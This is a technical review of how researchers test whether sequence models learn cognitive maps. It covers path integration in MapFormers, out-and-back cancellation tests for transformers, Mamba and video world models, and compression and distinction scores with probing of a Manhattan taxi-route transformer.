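The sparse test can't confirm this explanation, because it also makes more squares look alike. A model that recognised places partly by their surroundings would lose accuracy for that reason alone. Researchers could separate the effects of longer walks and emptier worlds by lengthening the walks while keeping half the squares empty, then emptying more squares while keeping the walks at 128 steps. Rambaud and colleagues varied two settings separately in another task, in which a model reads nested brackets and predicts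 which symbols may come next. They trained models on strings of 32 symbols nested four deep, then tested them on strings up to four times as long or up to 12 levels deeper. A one-layer MapFormer generalised better than a two-layer RoPE transformer to both longer and deeper strings.

### From one dimension to five

Rambaud and colleagues also restricted the movement in step 1 of the mechanism to a single number (a rank-1 ablation). The restricted model still worked on the line but failed on the square grid, as expected if the network stores movement there. With one number, "up" can only be a multiple of "right". If one step up counted the same as three steps right, the network could not distinguish the square three columns to the right from the one directly above. One number could in principle still label every square if a step up counted for as much as a whole row, but training did not find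 this solution, which would require the network to encode a range 64 times as large with the same precision.

Adding dimensions makes the task harder in a different way. Rambaud and colleagues used walks of 256 steps in a three-dimensional world 16 squares wide, and walks of only 16 steps in a five-dimensional world 5 squares wide. They also tested CoPE, an encoding that counts only selected tokens and can't count backwards. All the models in the table have one layer.

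| Model | 3D: familiar | 3D: sparse | 5D: familiar | 5D: sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| CoPE | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| MapWM | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| MapEM-s, position only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

In familiar conditions, RoPE and CoPE score much higher in five dimensions than in three, even though the five-dimensional layout is more complicated. On the sparse test, they score slightly lower in five dimensions. The short walks probably explain the higher familiar scores. If an agent in five dimensions chose every step independently, it would undo its previous step one time in ten, but four steps would trace a square only about one time in 125. Most returns in a 16-step walk therefore come from turning back, which a model can learn to handle by habit. CoPE trails MapEM-s by six points in familiar conditions and by 18 on the sparse test.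 MapEM-s also needed only a sixth as much training data.

### When a model with the right mechanism fails

MapWM does no better than RoPE in five dimensions, although it adds up movements in the same way as the versions that succeed. Rambaud and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. MapWM's 32 blocks are split among five directions, about six for each, and the same units also carry the content. A reader who saw only the scores of 0.75 and 0.35 might wrongly conclude that MapWM has no mechanism for path integration.

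Researchers can check for a capacity problem by enlarging the network and leaving the task unchanged. Rambaud and colleagues varied the head size on walks of 256 steps. The MapFormers failed to learn the task with 16 units but succeeded with more, and MapEM needed fewer units than MapWM. In separate experiments, MapEM also performed better than MapWM on longer walks and with a larger set of objects, which increases the demand on memory without changing the map.

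Small errors can also add up. If every observation token shifted the represented position by a hundredth of a square in the same direction, the error would be about one square after 100 steps and about five after 500. A model with this fault would do well on short routes and badly on long ones, even if it had learned the right movement for every action. *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026) reports that an encoding that accumulates a learned rotation for each token fails on long sequences, and compares it with a version that fixes the total rotation in advance.

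Longer sequences cause trouble in text as well. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025), which also proposes rotations that depend on the input, notes that rotary encodings are known to harm performance on sequences longer than those in training. When Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer MapWM on 1,024-token stretches of web text, it predicted text better than RoPE at every context length they tested, but its predictions still got much worse in longer contexts. They suspect, among other causes, that the learned speeds suit the training length and that the rotations eventually wrap around.

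A test with short routes can also miss a map because the model may not use it until it has read enough of the route. Baumgartner and colleagues found that their GPT-2 copy trained on random walks used a simple heuristic early in a walk and switched to map-based inference later, so short walks would have revealed only the heuristic.

Long walks can also hide a failure, because most returns in a random walk come soon after the previous visit. A model that handled short gaps and failed on long ones could still have a high average. Four-layer RoPE's 0.70 might hide this kind of difference. Plotting accuracy against the number of steps since the last visit would reveal it. Accuracy should drop abruptly beyond the gaps seen in training if the model learned a habit from short loops, and decline gradually if it has a slightly inaccurate map.

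## Testing whether opposite actions cancel

At step 3 of the worked route, the agent moved left from the bell and was back at the cup. A model with a map predicts the cup because moving left cancels the previous move to the right. Every pair of opposite actions should cancel in this way, from every starting place. Rambaud and colleagues write this requirement as W(−a)W(a) = I, where W(a) is the matrix that changes the position code when the agent takes action a, W(−a) is the matrix for the opposite action, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every code unchanged.

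Take a block that turns 30° for each step right and −30° for each step left. The two matrices are

W(right) = [0.866, −0.5; 0.5, 0.866] and W(left) = [0.866, 0.5; −0.5, 0.866].

Their product is [1, 0; 0, 1], the identity. A block that starts at 50° goes to 80° and back to 50°, and one that starts at 200° goes to 230° and back to 200°.

Now suppose training has given "left" an angle of −28°. One step out and back leaves the block 2° from where it started, a fifteenth of a square. That is probably too little to change the prediction, so a test that uses only single steps would miss the fault. Eight steps each way leave the block 16° away, more than half a square, and fifteen each way leave it a whole square away.

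In the behavioural form of the test, the agent goes out several steps and retraces them with the opposite moves, and the model predicts what was at the start. If the agent goes out only one step, the model can succeed by copying the observation from two steps earlier. On longer trips the observations return in reverse order, so a model could learn to reproduce them backwards without tracking position. Researchers can detect both shortcuts by changing one move on the way back. After "right, right, left, left" the agent is at its starting square, but after "right, right, left, right" it is not. A model that predicts the starting observation both times has not used the moves.

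A transition cache with a reversal rule is harder to detect, but aliasing, where different locations produce the same observation, reveals it. In a row with a cup followed by two identical bells, moving left from a bell leads to either the cup or the other bell, depending on which bell it is.

### Opposite actions as opposite vectors

The neural form of the test compares what the network has learned for each action. Rambaud and colleagues measured the cosine between pairs of a MapFormer's movement vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a network trained on the square grid, the cosine was −1 for left and right, and for up and down. Before training, the vectors had pointed in random directions.

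This evidence is more general than the results of any set of test walks. The rotation angles are a linear function of the movement vector, so two vectors that sum to zero give opposite angles in every block. Each action's rotation is also the same wherever the agent is, so the moves cancel from every starting place, including those no test walk has reached.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so movements of 30° and −28° have a cosine of −1 even though they don't fully cancel. Researchers should therefore also check that the two vectors sum to nearly zero. In the trained network, the vectors for left and up were far from perpendicular, but this doesn't prevent opposite actions from cancelling. The vectors within each pair must point in opposite directions, while the two pairs only have to lie along different lines.

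In the bracket task, the network's code similarly moved in opposite directions for the opening and closing bracket of each type, and the directions for the two types were perpendicular. Closing a bracket therefore returned the code to where it was before the bracket opened.

### Encodings that cannot step back

Some designs prevent nonzero steps in opposite directions from cancelling, regardless of training. CoPE, the encoding that counts only selected tokens, gives each token a value between 0 and 1 and measures the distance between two tokens by summing the values in between. If a step right counts 1, a step left would have to count −1, which is outside that range. The network could make the pair cancel by giving both moves a value of 0, but then it would not register movement.

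One-layer CoPE scored 0.63 on the line in familiar conditions, with large differences between training runs, and 0.65 on the grid. With four layers it reached 0.88 on the line but only 0.65 on the sparse test. Later layers could in principle count left and right moves separately and compare the totals, so the encoding's limit does not apply to every network that uses it.

PathAtt updates its position encoding with reflections. In the simplest case, a token reflects the code in a mirror perpendicular to a unit vector u, using the matrix I − 2uuᵀ. A rotation takes two reflections, and its angle is twice the angle between the mirrors. Since an observation follows every move, the two tokens could together rotate the code. If all observations share one mirror, the mirrors for "right" and "left" can be tilted 15° from it in opposite directions. A step one way then turns the code by 30° and a step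 the other way by −30°, so opposite steps cancel. PathAtt's score of 0.99 on the line is consistent with this kind of solution.

On the grid it scored 0.64. "Right" and "up" would both have to share the observations' mirror there, and rotations built this way generally give different results when their order changes. But moving right then up must lead to the same square as moving up then right. Rambaud and colleagues explain the failure more generally by saying that reflections of this type are too simple for the structure of a grid.

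Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that can process a sequence in parallel during training. At each token it multiplies the numbers in its internal state by factors between 0 and 1, so that old information fades. If "right" multiplies a number by 0.9, "left" must multiply it by about 1.11 to cancel this, which is outside the permitted range. Allowing larger factors would make the network unstable. After 100 steps right, the number has shrunk to less than 0.003% of its original size. Reversing those steps would multiply it by about 38,000, along with any error it had picked up by then.

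Rambaud and colleagues built a variant called MAmPa, which replaces the shrinking factors with rotations. They trained both networks, each with an internal state of 32 units, on short walks over the grid. The table gives the revisit accuracies and sequence lengths.

| Model | Familiar (32) | Dense (16) | Sparse (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| MAmPa | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
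| MapWM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain from 0.38 to 0.84 fits the argument about inverses, but better memory may account for part of it, since rotations also keep the contents of the state from shrinking. MAmPa's remaining errors probably arise because Mamba blends each token with its neighbours before computing the movement, which mixes actions with observations, and because it lacks the softmax that helps transformers recall stored items.

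### Learning an inverse from examples

A network that can represent an inverse still has to learn it. Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, using artificial worlds that have 1,024 states and no geometry. In one type of world, "left" links each state to another at random, with no two states leading to the same one, and "right" reverses every link. Each state has its own token, so there is no aliasing.

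They withheld 5% of the transitions from training, choosing only ones that could be inferred from the rest. For example, if the training data included a step left from state 1 to state 2, they might withhold the step right from 2 to 1. They also searched each world for accidental rules, such as two different strings of actions that always lead to the same state, and discarded any world that had one.

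The models trained on two-step paths. In next-state training, a model reads the starting state, the first action, the resulting state and the second action, and predicts each state in turn. Compositional training uses the same paths but leaves the intermediate state out of the input. The model still has to predict that state, then continue from its own internal activity.

The training method determined whether transformers could predict the withheld inverse transitions. A four-layer transformer with next-state training learned every transition it saw but got only 0.4% of the withheld ones right, no better than chance. Making the network 17 times as large, the world eight times as large or the training twice as long did not help. With compositional training, transformers got at least 93% of the withheld inverse transitions right.

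Detkov and Thomson repeated the comparison with recurrent networks and state-space models, and with two other rules. Under the first rule, the order of two actions makes no difference. Under the second, one action equals two others in succession, as "grandparent" equals "parent" applied twice. Models given compositional training averaged 96% across the three rules and all architectures, while those given next-state training stayed at chance.

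A likely reason is that a transition cache fully solves next-state training. Each answer depends only on the latest state and action, so the network can memorise about 2,000 separate facts. When the intermediate state is hidden, after the first action the network has to produce an internal code that the second action can work on, which puts "left" and "right" into a shared code.

Transformers with compositional training got all the seen transitions right after 1,200 training steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right. A researcher who stopped when training accuracy reached 100% would have concluded that the network could not learn inverses. In the "grandparent" type of world, accuracy also depended on how often the rule appeared in the training data, rising from 2% with 31 instances to 93% with 922.

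When a model gave the wrong answer about where "left" leads from a state, it often named the state that "right" leads to, as if the two actions were the same. These copy errors made up 64% of the mistakes after next-state training and 36% after compositional training, although the training data contradicted the copying rule at almost every state. Examining the errors can therefore show that a model with near-zero accuracy is following a systematic but wrong rule.

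The models did not learn periodicity from either kind of training. Periodicity is the rule that repeating one action a certain number of times leads back to the start, as four quarter turns do. Detkov and Thomson tried cycles of three, four and five actions and training paths of up to eight steps, which is long enough to contain a full cycle. Every model stayed at chance, so learning that opposite actions cancel does not carry over to other ways of returning to a place.

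#### Inferences that depend on other inferences

An inverse takes one inference, because reversing a known step gives the answer. Detkov and Thomson also measured what happens when an answer depends on other missing answers, in worlds where the order of two actions doesn't matter. In these worlds, the paths "forward, right" and "right, forward" together form the four sides of a square. If three sides are known, the fourth can be inferred, and its proof depth is 1. If one of those three must be inferred first, the depth is 2, and so on.

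With two-step training paths, accuracy fell from 95% at depth 1 to 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4, and was at chance beyond that. Longer training paths improved accuracy. Four-step paths raised it to 95% at depth 2, though it levelled off at roughly 20% at the greatest depths.

The models also learned shallow transitions before deep ones, and each depth up to 4 took about twice as many training steps as the one before. Only 3% of the correct answers appeared before the model had learned the missing answers they depended on, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled transitions of the same depth. The greater difficulty of deeper transitions therefore does not fully explain the order. The networks seem to build later inferences on earlier ones, which fits a map that spreads outwards from what the model has seen.

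#### The same test with images

In a visual version of the test, Detkov and Thomson had an agent move left, right, forward and back through AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, while a model predicted the next view. They counted a prediction as correct if the true next view had the highest likelihood of any image in the dataset. Neighbouring views look alike, so they included a baseline that only shifts the pixels of the current view. They also trained models to predict a place label instead of an image. The table gives accuracy on withheld steps.

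| Rule and output | Pixel shift | Intermediate views shown | Intermediate views hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite moves cancel, image | 41% | 50% | 83% |
| Order makes no difference, image | 44% | 51% | 93% |
| Opposite moves cancel, label | – | chance | 94% |
| Order makes no difference, label | – | chance | 98% |

A score of 50% would look like partial success without the baseline. Performance fell to chance with labels, which suggests that the models trained on visible views relied mostly on similarity between images.

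### Why MapFormers learn cancellation anyway

MapFormers seem to contradict these results, because they learn that moving left cancels moving right even though they receive an observation after every move, much as in next-state training.

One possible explanation is that their observations do not reveal the agent's position, so showing them may be almost the same as showing nothing. An agent that finds a bell on the training grid could be on any of about 128 squares, so a transition cache fails. In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, by contrast, the intermediate state completely identifies the position, so the model does not need to track it.

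The MapFormer's design must also help, since it applies the same rotation for "left" everywhere. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary four-layer transformer also did well on the line with the same kind of input. In the 1,024-state worlds, by contrast, four-layer transformers failed completely when their input included the intermediate states.

The two tasks also differ in how many worlds they use: every navigation sequence comes from a new world, while Detkov and Thomson trained each model in a single world. Neither team tested which difference matters. Researchers could give every square of the grid its own token and reshuffle the tokens for each sequence, which would remove the ambiguity but keep the worlds new. They could also run a second experiment that keeps one world throughout training and leaves its observations ambiguous. If ambiguity is the cause, ordinary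 transformers should learn cancellation only in the second experiment.

### Out-and-back tests of video world models

Video world models generate the view from a moving camera, frame by frame, in response to actions. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Stable World Models*, tested whether such models return to the view they started from. The model carries out an action N times and its inverse N times, and the researchers compare the last frame with the first. Their score is

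2·d(start, end) / [d(start, middle) + d(end, middle)],

where d measures how different two images look and "middle" is the frame at the turning point. A perfect return scores 0. A score of 1 means that the end differs from the start as much as the two differ, on average, from the middle. Dividing by the movement keeps a model from earning a good score by hardly moving the camera.

DIAMOND, a model trained on recordings of the shooting game Counter-Strike, scored 0.88 after turning left for 16 steps and right for 16. A second model, trained on walks through a 3D maze, scored 0.98. Doors and pictures disappeared, and sometimes the camera had shifted to a different spot.

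These scores do not show that the models treat left and right incorrectly. DIAMOND received only the last four frames as context, which no longer included the starting view by the end of the trip. Extending the context to 16 frames improved the score to 0.82. Kwon and colleagues got a better result, 0.78, without extending the context, by briefly training the model on clips played backwards with an "undo" version of each action. All the recordings came from one game map, so a model that tracked its position could have redrawn the view from what it had learned about the map.

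Later work separates memory from movement more clearly. *Echo-Memory* (King, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of storing earlier frames in a video model while keeping the training procedure and the handling of camera movements the same. The camera turned away from a conspicuous object and back, and a vision-language model rated from 0 to 100 how well the video preserved the object and scene. Increasing the stored context from one frame to 20 raised the rating from 12 to 59, and a recurrent memory reached 69. Since the action input was the same throughout, these gains must come mainly from memory. Image quality along a recorded path was a poor guide to these ratings. One compact memory produced better images than the single-frame version on such paths but scored only 6 when the camera turned back.

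Opposite movements can also fail to cancel. In *MIND*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models follow ten paths and retrace them. On a path that went left and then right, Matrix-Game 2.0 stood still instead of going left and ended up far to the right of its starting point. The researchers' own model went left but failed to return to its starting point. Comparing outbound and return frames would not reliably catch such errors, because the frames match perfectly if the camera never moves. The benchmark in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) guards against this by moving the camera for another 32 steps after it returns and checking the result against frames from a real video.

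*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two abilities in tests of 14 models on return trips. One measure compares matching frames from the two halves of the trip, and another compares the camera's movements. AC3D scored 0.91 for frames and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 0.33, but their movement scores were almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.64.

A more direct approach is to recover the camera's path from the generated video and measure how far it ends from the start. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Group Actions*, did this for NWM, a model trained on recordings from mobile robots. On a scale that combines position and heading, its average error was 2.29 after moving out and back, but 2.10 when it was told to stand still. Much of the failure to return may therefore come from drift unrelated to opposite actions, or from noise in the recovered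 path, so a test of cancellation needs a stand-still control. Extra training that penalised both kinds of error reduced each to 1.95. The same training reduced DIAMOND's out-and-back error from 2.38 to 2.16.

### When retracing steps should not restore the position

A model with a correct map should sometimes predict that opposite actions do not cancel. An agent that tries to walk left into a wall stays where it is, and a step right then takes it one square away from its starting point. Because "left" can bring the agent to the same square from two different ones, no single action always undoes it. In the AI2-THOR rooms, where furniture blocks some moves, opposite moves cancelled only about 80% of the time, and Detkov and Thomson withheld only steps away from obstacles. Scoring the blocked moves separately would show whether a model has learned when opposite moves don't cancel. Other actions,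 such as Kwon and colleagues' example of firing a gun, have no inverse at all.

Family relations cause a similar problem. A child of someone's parent may be that person or a sibling. Detkov and Thomson built family trees in which every parent has one child and, with a set probability, a second. When there were no second children, parent and child were true inverses, and a transformer with compositional training got 99% of the withheld relations right. A 10% chance of a second child reduced this to 63%, a 50% chance to 13%, and a chance of 75% or more to at most 3%. The withheld relations still followed from the rest, so the model had learned something close to a strict inverse that did not extend to the looser relation.

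Rambaud and colleagues avoided ambiguous answers in their family trees by using "oldest child" instead of "child". Their other relations were mother, father, spouse, and older and younger sibling. The vector test still needs care with "spouse", because it is its own inverse and has no separate opposite action whose vector could point the other way. A rotation can represent "spouse" as a half turn, since two half turns make a full circle.

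"Mother" has no inverse, because siblings share a mother. Rotations preserve distances, so if two siblings have different codes, rotating each to reach their mother gives two codes that are just as far apart. Even so, a MapFormer with larger, eight-dimensional rotations scored 1.00 on revisits in familiar conditions and 0.91 on longer walks. It may have matched codes loosely enough to treat several as the same person. A perfect score on these family trees is therefore weaker evidence of an exact map than a perfect score on a grid.

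The larger rotations were necessary because the order of family relations matters, and adding up movements discards it. MapFormers that only add movements scored about 0.7. The network with larger rotations has to multiply its matrices one after another, as the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does.

Where order matters, the agent has to undo its actions in reverse order. Suppose it faces north, takes a step forward and turns right. Turning left and then stepping back returns it to its starting point. If it steps back before turning left, while still facing east, it moves west and ends 1.41 steps from the start. A model that predicts the agent will not return in this case is correct.

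The same difficulty arises within a single action that combines a step with a turn. Wang and colleagues write such an action as a rotation R and a displacement p. Its exact inverse is the rotation Rᵀ with the displacement −Rᵀp. Their experiments instead reverse the sign of each number, which is close enough when the turns are small. For a step forward combined with a 10° turn, this shortcut would leave even a perfect simulator 0.17 steps from its starting point.

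## Testing whether different routes to one place are treated alike

Cancellation is the simplest case of a broader rule that two routes to the same place should allow the same continuations. An agent can do and find the same things from a square whether it got there by "right, up" or "up, right".

On a grid, a MapFormer automatically treats two routes to the same place alike because it adds up the moves. An ordinary sequence model receives the routes as different strings of tokens and has to learn that they are equivalent.

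A good test checks that the model treats routes to the same place alike and also distinguishes routes to different places. The first check alone would not rule out a transition cache, which ignores how the agent reached a square but confuses squares that look alike, such as the two with bells on the worked route.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these two requirements into scores called compression and distinction. The scores apply to any world with a finite number of states, where each action either leads to one definite next state or is illegal. They are based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of actions is legal from one and illegal from the other. Researchers can therefore compare states using only a model's output.

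Take a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts on square 1, moves left or right, and can't pass the ends. Here are three routes:

| Route | Moves | Ends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, left | square 2 |
| B | right, left, right | square 2 |
| C | right, right | square 3 |

Squares 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, left and right, so distinguishing them takes a test of at least two moves. The sequence "left, left" is legal from square 3 but hits the wall from square 2.

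The Myhill-Nerode boundary between square 3 and square 2 is the set of continuations that are legal from square 3 but become illegal from square 2 only at the last move. It includes "left, left" but not "left, left, right", which is already illegal from square 2 at its second move. The only other members with four or fewer moves are "right, left, left, left" and "left, right, left, left".

A language model gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues set a threshold, normally 1%. The model accepts a continuation if every token in it has a probability above the threshold. The distinction test then compares the model's boundary with the true one:

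- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after route C but not after route A. If the model gets only "left, left" right, its recall is one third.
- Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is really legal from square 3 and illegal from square 2. If the model's boundary consists of "left, left" and "right, right", its precision is one half, because "right, right" is legal from both squares.

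The compression test compares routes A and B, which end on the same square. The true boundary is therefore empty, and any difference in what the model accepts is an error. Checking every continuation would take too long, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations after one route and check each token in them after the other route. The pair fails if any token falls below the threshold, and the compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

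Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a cognitive map. Two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, but it has no information about the board and its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

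Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence names the origin and destination, gives a compass direction for every move, and finishes with an end token. It includes no observations along the way. Unlike the grids in earlier sections, the map is the same in every sequence, so a transformer can memorise it.

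Three transformers were each trained on a different set of routes. The first set contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random traffic delays to the streets. The third contained 91 million random walks. The transformer trained on the first set had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

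Another test simulated a driver's detours. At each move, with a set probability, a program replaced the model's turn with a different legal one. The replacement was either random or, in the "adversarial" version, the turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
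| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Valid routes, 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

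The first model found the shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. But replacing 1% of its turns at random reduced the share of its routes that were valid to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%.

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from each model. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever it can. When a model makes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the route continue for the most moves. The random-walk model's map contained streets that faced the wrong way and others that passed over whole blocks. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled a street in some of them to match the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

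The control doesn't rule out that flyovers could come from a model that has a correct map but loses track of its position. Such a model continues the route as if it were somewhere else, and the algorithm then has to draw a street to wherever the remaining moves fit. In a mislabelled route, the remaining moves still start from the right intersection, so the false street joins two neighbours.

The type of training data made an even larger difference in Othello, where a transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. Keyon Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* that random play exposes a model to the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

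The taxi scores also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run, the random-walk model's compression was 0.16 at a threshold of 10%, 0.46 at 1% and 0.79 at 0.01%. At 0.01%, its distinction precision was still 1.00 and its recall 0.97, so it came much closer to passing all three tests. At 0.0001%, its compression reached 0.99, but its recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted almost everything.

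The shortest-path models learned in training to give very little probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. These turns fall below the threshold and the test counts them as rejected, so even a shortest-path model with a perfect map would lose recall. The test routes were also random walks, which these models were not trained on.

### A faithful map in the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They computed a direction representing each intersection by averaging the model's activity over many visits and subtracting the average for all intersections. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90% accurate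 for 99.6% of intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues then changed the encoded position. They used scenes in which the taxi is one move from its destination and a second intersection is also one move away but requires a different turn. They subtracted the code for the taxi's real intersection and added the code for the second. If the model uses the code, it should now choose the turn that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 such scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the codes of random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

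The model had also learned how the intersections connect. For each compass direction, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The probes identified the correct intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the probes' training, including moves the taxi did not make.

The model works out its current position from the positions it encoded at earlier moves. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing those earlier positions reduced the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the codes for the earlier moves themselves reduced it only to 99.0%. The model therefore seems to perform a form of path integration, updating a running position at each step instead of adding up the whole route again.

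#### How a correct map produces illegal turns

The model encodes more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among their codes lies in only 244 of those dimensions. The codes therefore overlap, which is called superposition. When the model encodes one intersection, on average it also activates the most similar other code about two thirds as strongly. The correct code is usually still the strongest, but if it weakens or noise increases, the code for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real position.

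Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. When the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is therefore often still legal. The model can then recover the correct position from earlier positions.

Vafa and colleagues' map reconstruction used unusually difficult rides, with origins and destinations typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides. Yet 57% of the illegal turns happened in these states. Only 8.5% of the test rides contained an illegal turn. Vafa and colleagues had counted about 20% of the routes as invalid, so many of the invalid routes probably followed real streets but didn't reach the destination in time.

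Detours had a similar effect. A single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than one of the model's own turns. But repeated adversarial turns kept pushing the taxi away from its destination, along routes very different from those in training.

Interventions support this account. In about a quarter of the failures, the strongest code was for a wrong but similar intersection. In these cases, clearing the noise from the position code reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 80%, and strengthening the correct signal reduced it by 56%. Edits of the same size in random directions served as controls.

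### Why compression fell when the position was right

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the position the model represented at the end of each route in 146 pairs, 94 of which had failed the compression test. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct intersection. This suggests that the test was not detecting a failure to merge the two routes, because the model should then have represented different positions at their ends.

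They next kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. At each of 60 intersections, they took two 12-move routes and gave them destinations at seven different distances. The table shows five of these distances.

| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Illegal turns per 1,000 moves | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
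| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but both routes still decoded to the right intersection in 419 of 420 cases. The model had merged the routes correctly when the test began and made its errors later, while continuing them.

The pass rule explains part of the fall, since one improbable token fails a pair. If each token independently had a 99.9% chance of clearing the threshold, a pair would pass 60% of the time with 17-move continuations and only 8% of the time with 85-move continuations. But length can't explain the whole fall, because the continuations in the last three rows are about equally long, while compression drops from 0.700 to 0.167 and illegal turns become almost eight times as common.

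Beckmann and colleagues also added the code for the correct intersection after every move. This raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, so some of the failures occurred because the model lost track of its position. Nearly a third of the pairs still failed the compression test even with the correct code added, so either the edit was too crude or the routes differed in other ways that mattered.

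### Models that did lack the map

The same methods gave a very different result for the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues tested each model on new rides of the kind it had trained on, so an unfamiliar type of route can't explain the difference.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
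| Intersections where moving the position usually changed the turn as predicted | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Legal moves for which a probe found the next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose code gave the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |

The noisy-path model was as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in training, so the type of route is the most likely cause. A shortest path usually leads towards its destination, and both shortest-path models had learned to encode that direction. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded direction, the models travelled in the new one, with an average error of about 25°. A model can do much of the task by heading towards its destination, but after a detour it needs more than the direction.

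The 12.7% figure seems to conflict with the result from the original probe, which decoded the shortest-path model's position correctly 91% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a linear probe on this model, which reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But when they used the probe's directions to move the encoded position, the model made the predicted turn in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions. The model's activity therefore contains much information about position that has little influence on its turns. Another kind of code could still exist, so the evidence that these models lack a usable map is strong but not conclusive.

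### Later scores on the taxi test

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller transformers on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% random detours, an ordinary transformer completed 85% of routes, up from 74% for the original model. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. Their compression scores were 0.65 and 0.71, respectively.

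When Beckmann and colleagues scored the same two models with the original code, they got 0.523 and 0.556. Differences of this size between papers may therefore come from how each team ran the test. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) defines the score differently, as the share of continuations that pass instead of the share of pairs, so a single bad token lowers the score much less.

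Teoh and colleagues' results also weaken the evidence for a link between compression and handling detours. One of their models, trained with a method called JTP to predict eight tokens ahead, scored only 0.32 for compression but completed 87% of the routes with detours, slightly more than the ordinary transformer.

### Fine-tuning on new tasks

A model that organises what it has learned by place should also use places when it learns something new. If a few examples show that one route to square 2 of the corridor has the label "1", the model should give the same label to other routes that end there. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which works as follows:

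1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences ending in that state share it.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, which means training it a little further on the new task.
3. Record its predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

One score measures how consistently the model gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state. The other measures how well it separates sequences that end in different states. The first is the counterpart of compression and the second of distinction. On both scales, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

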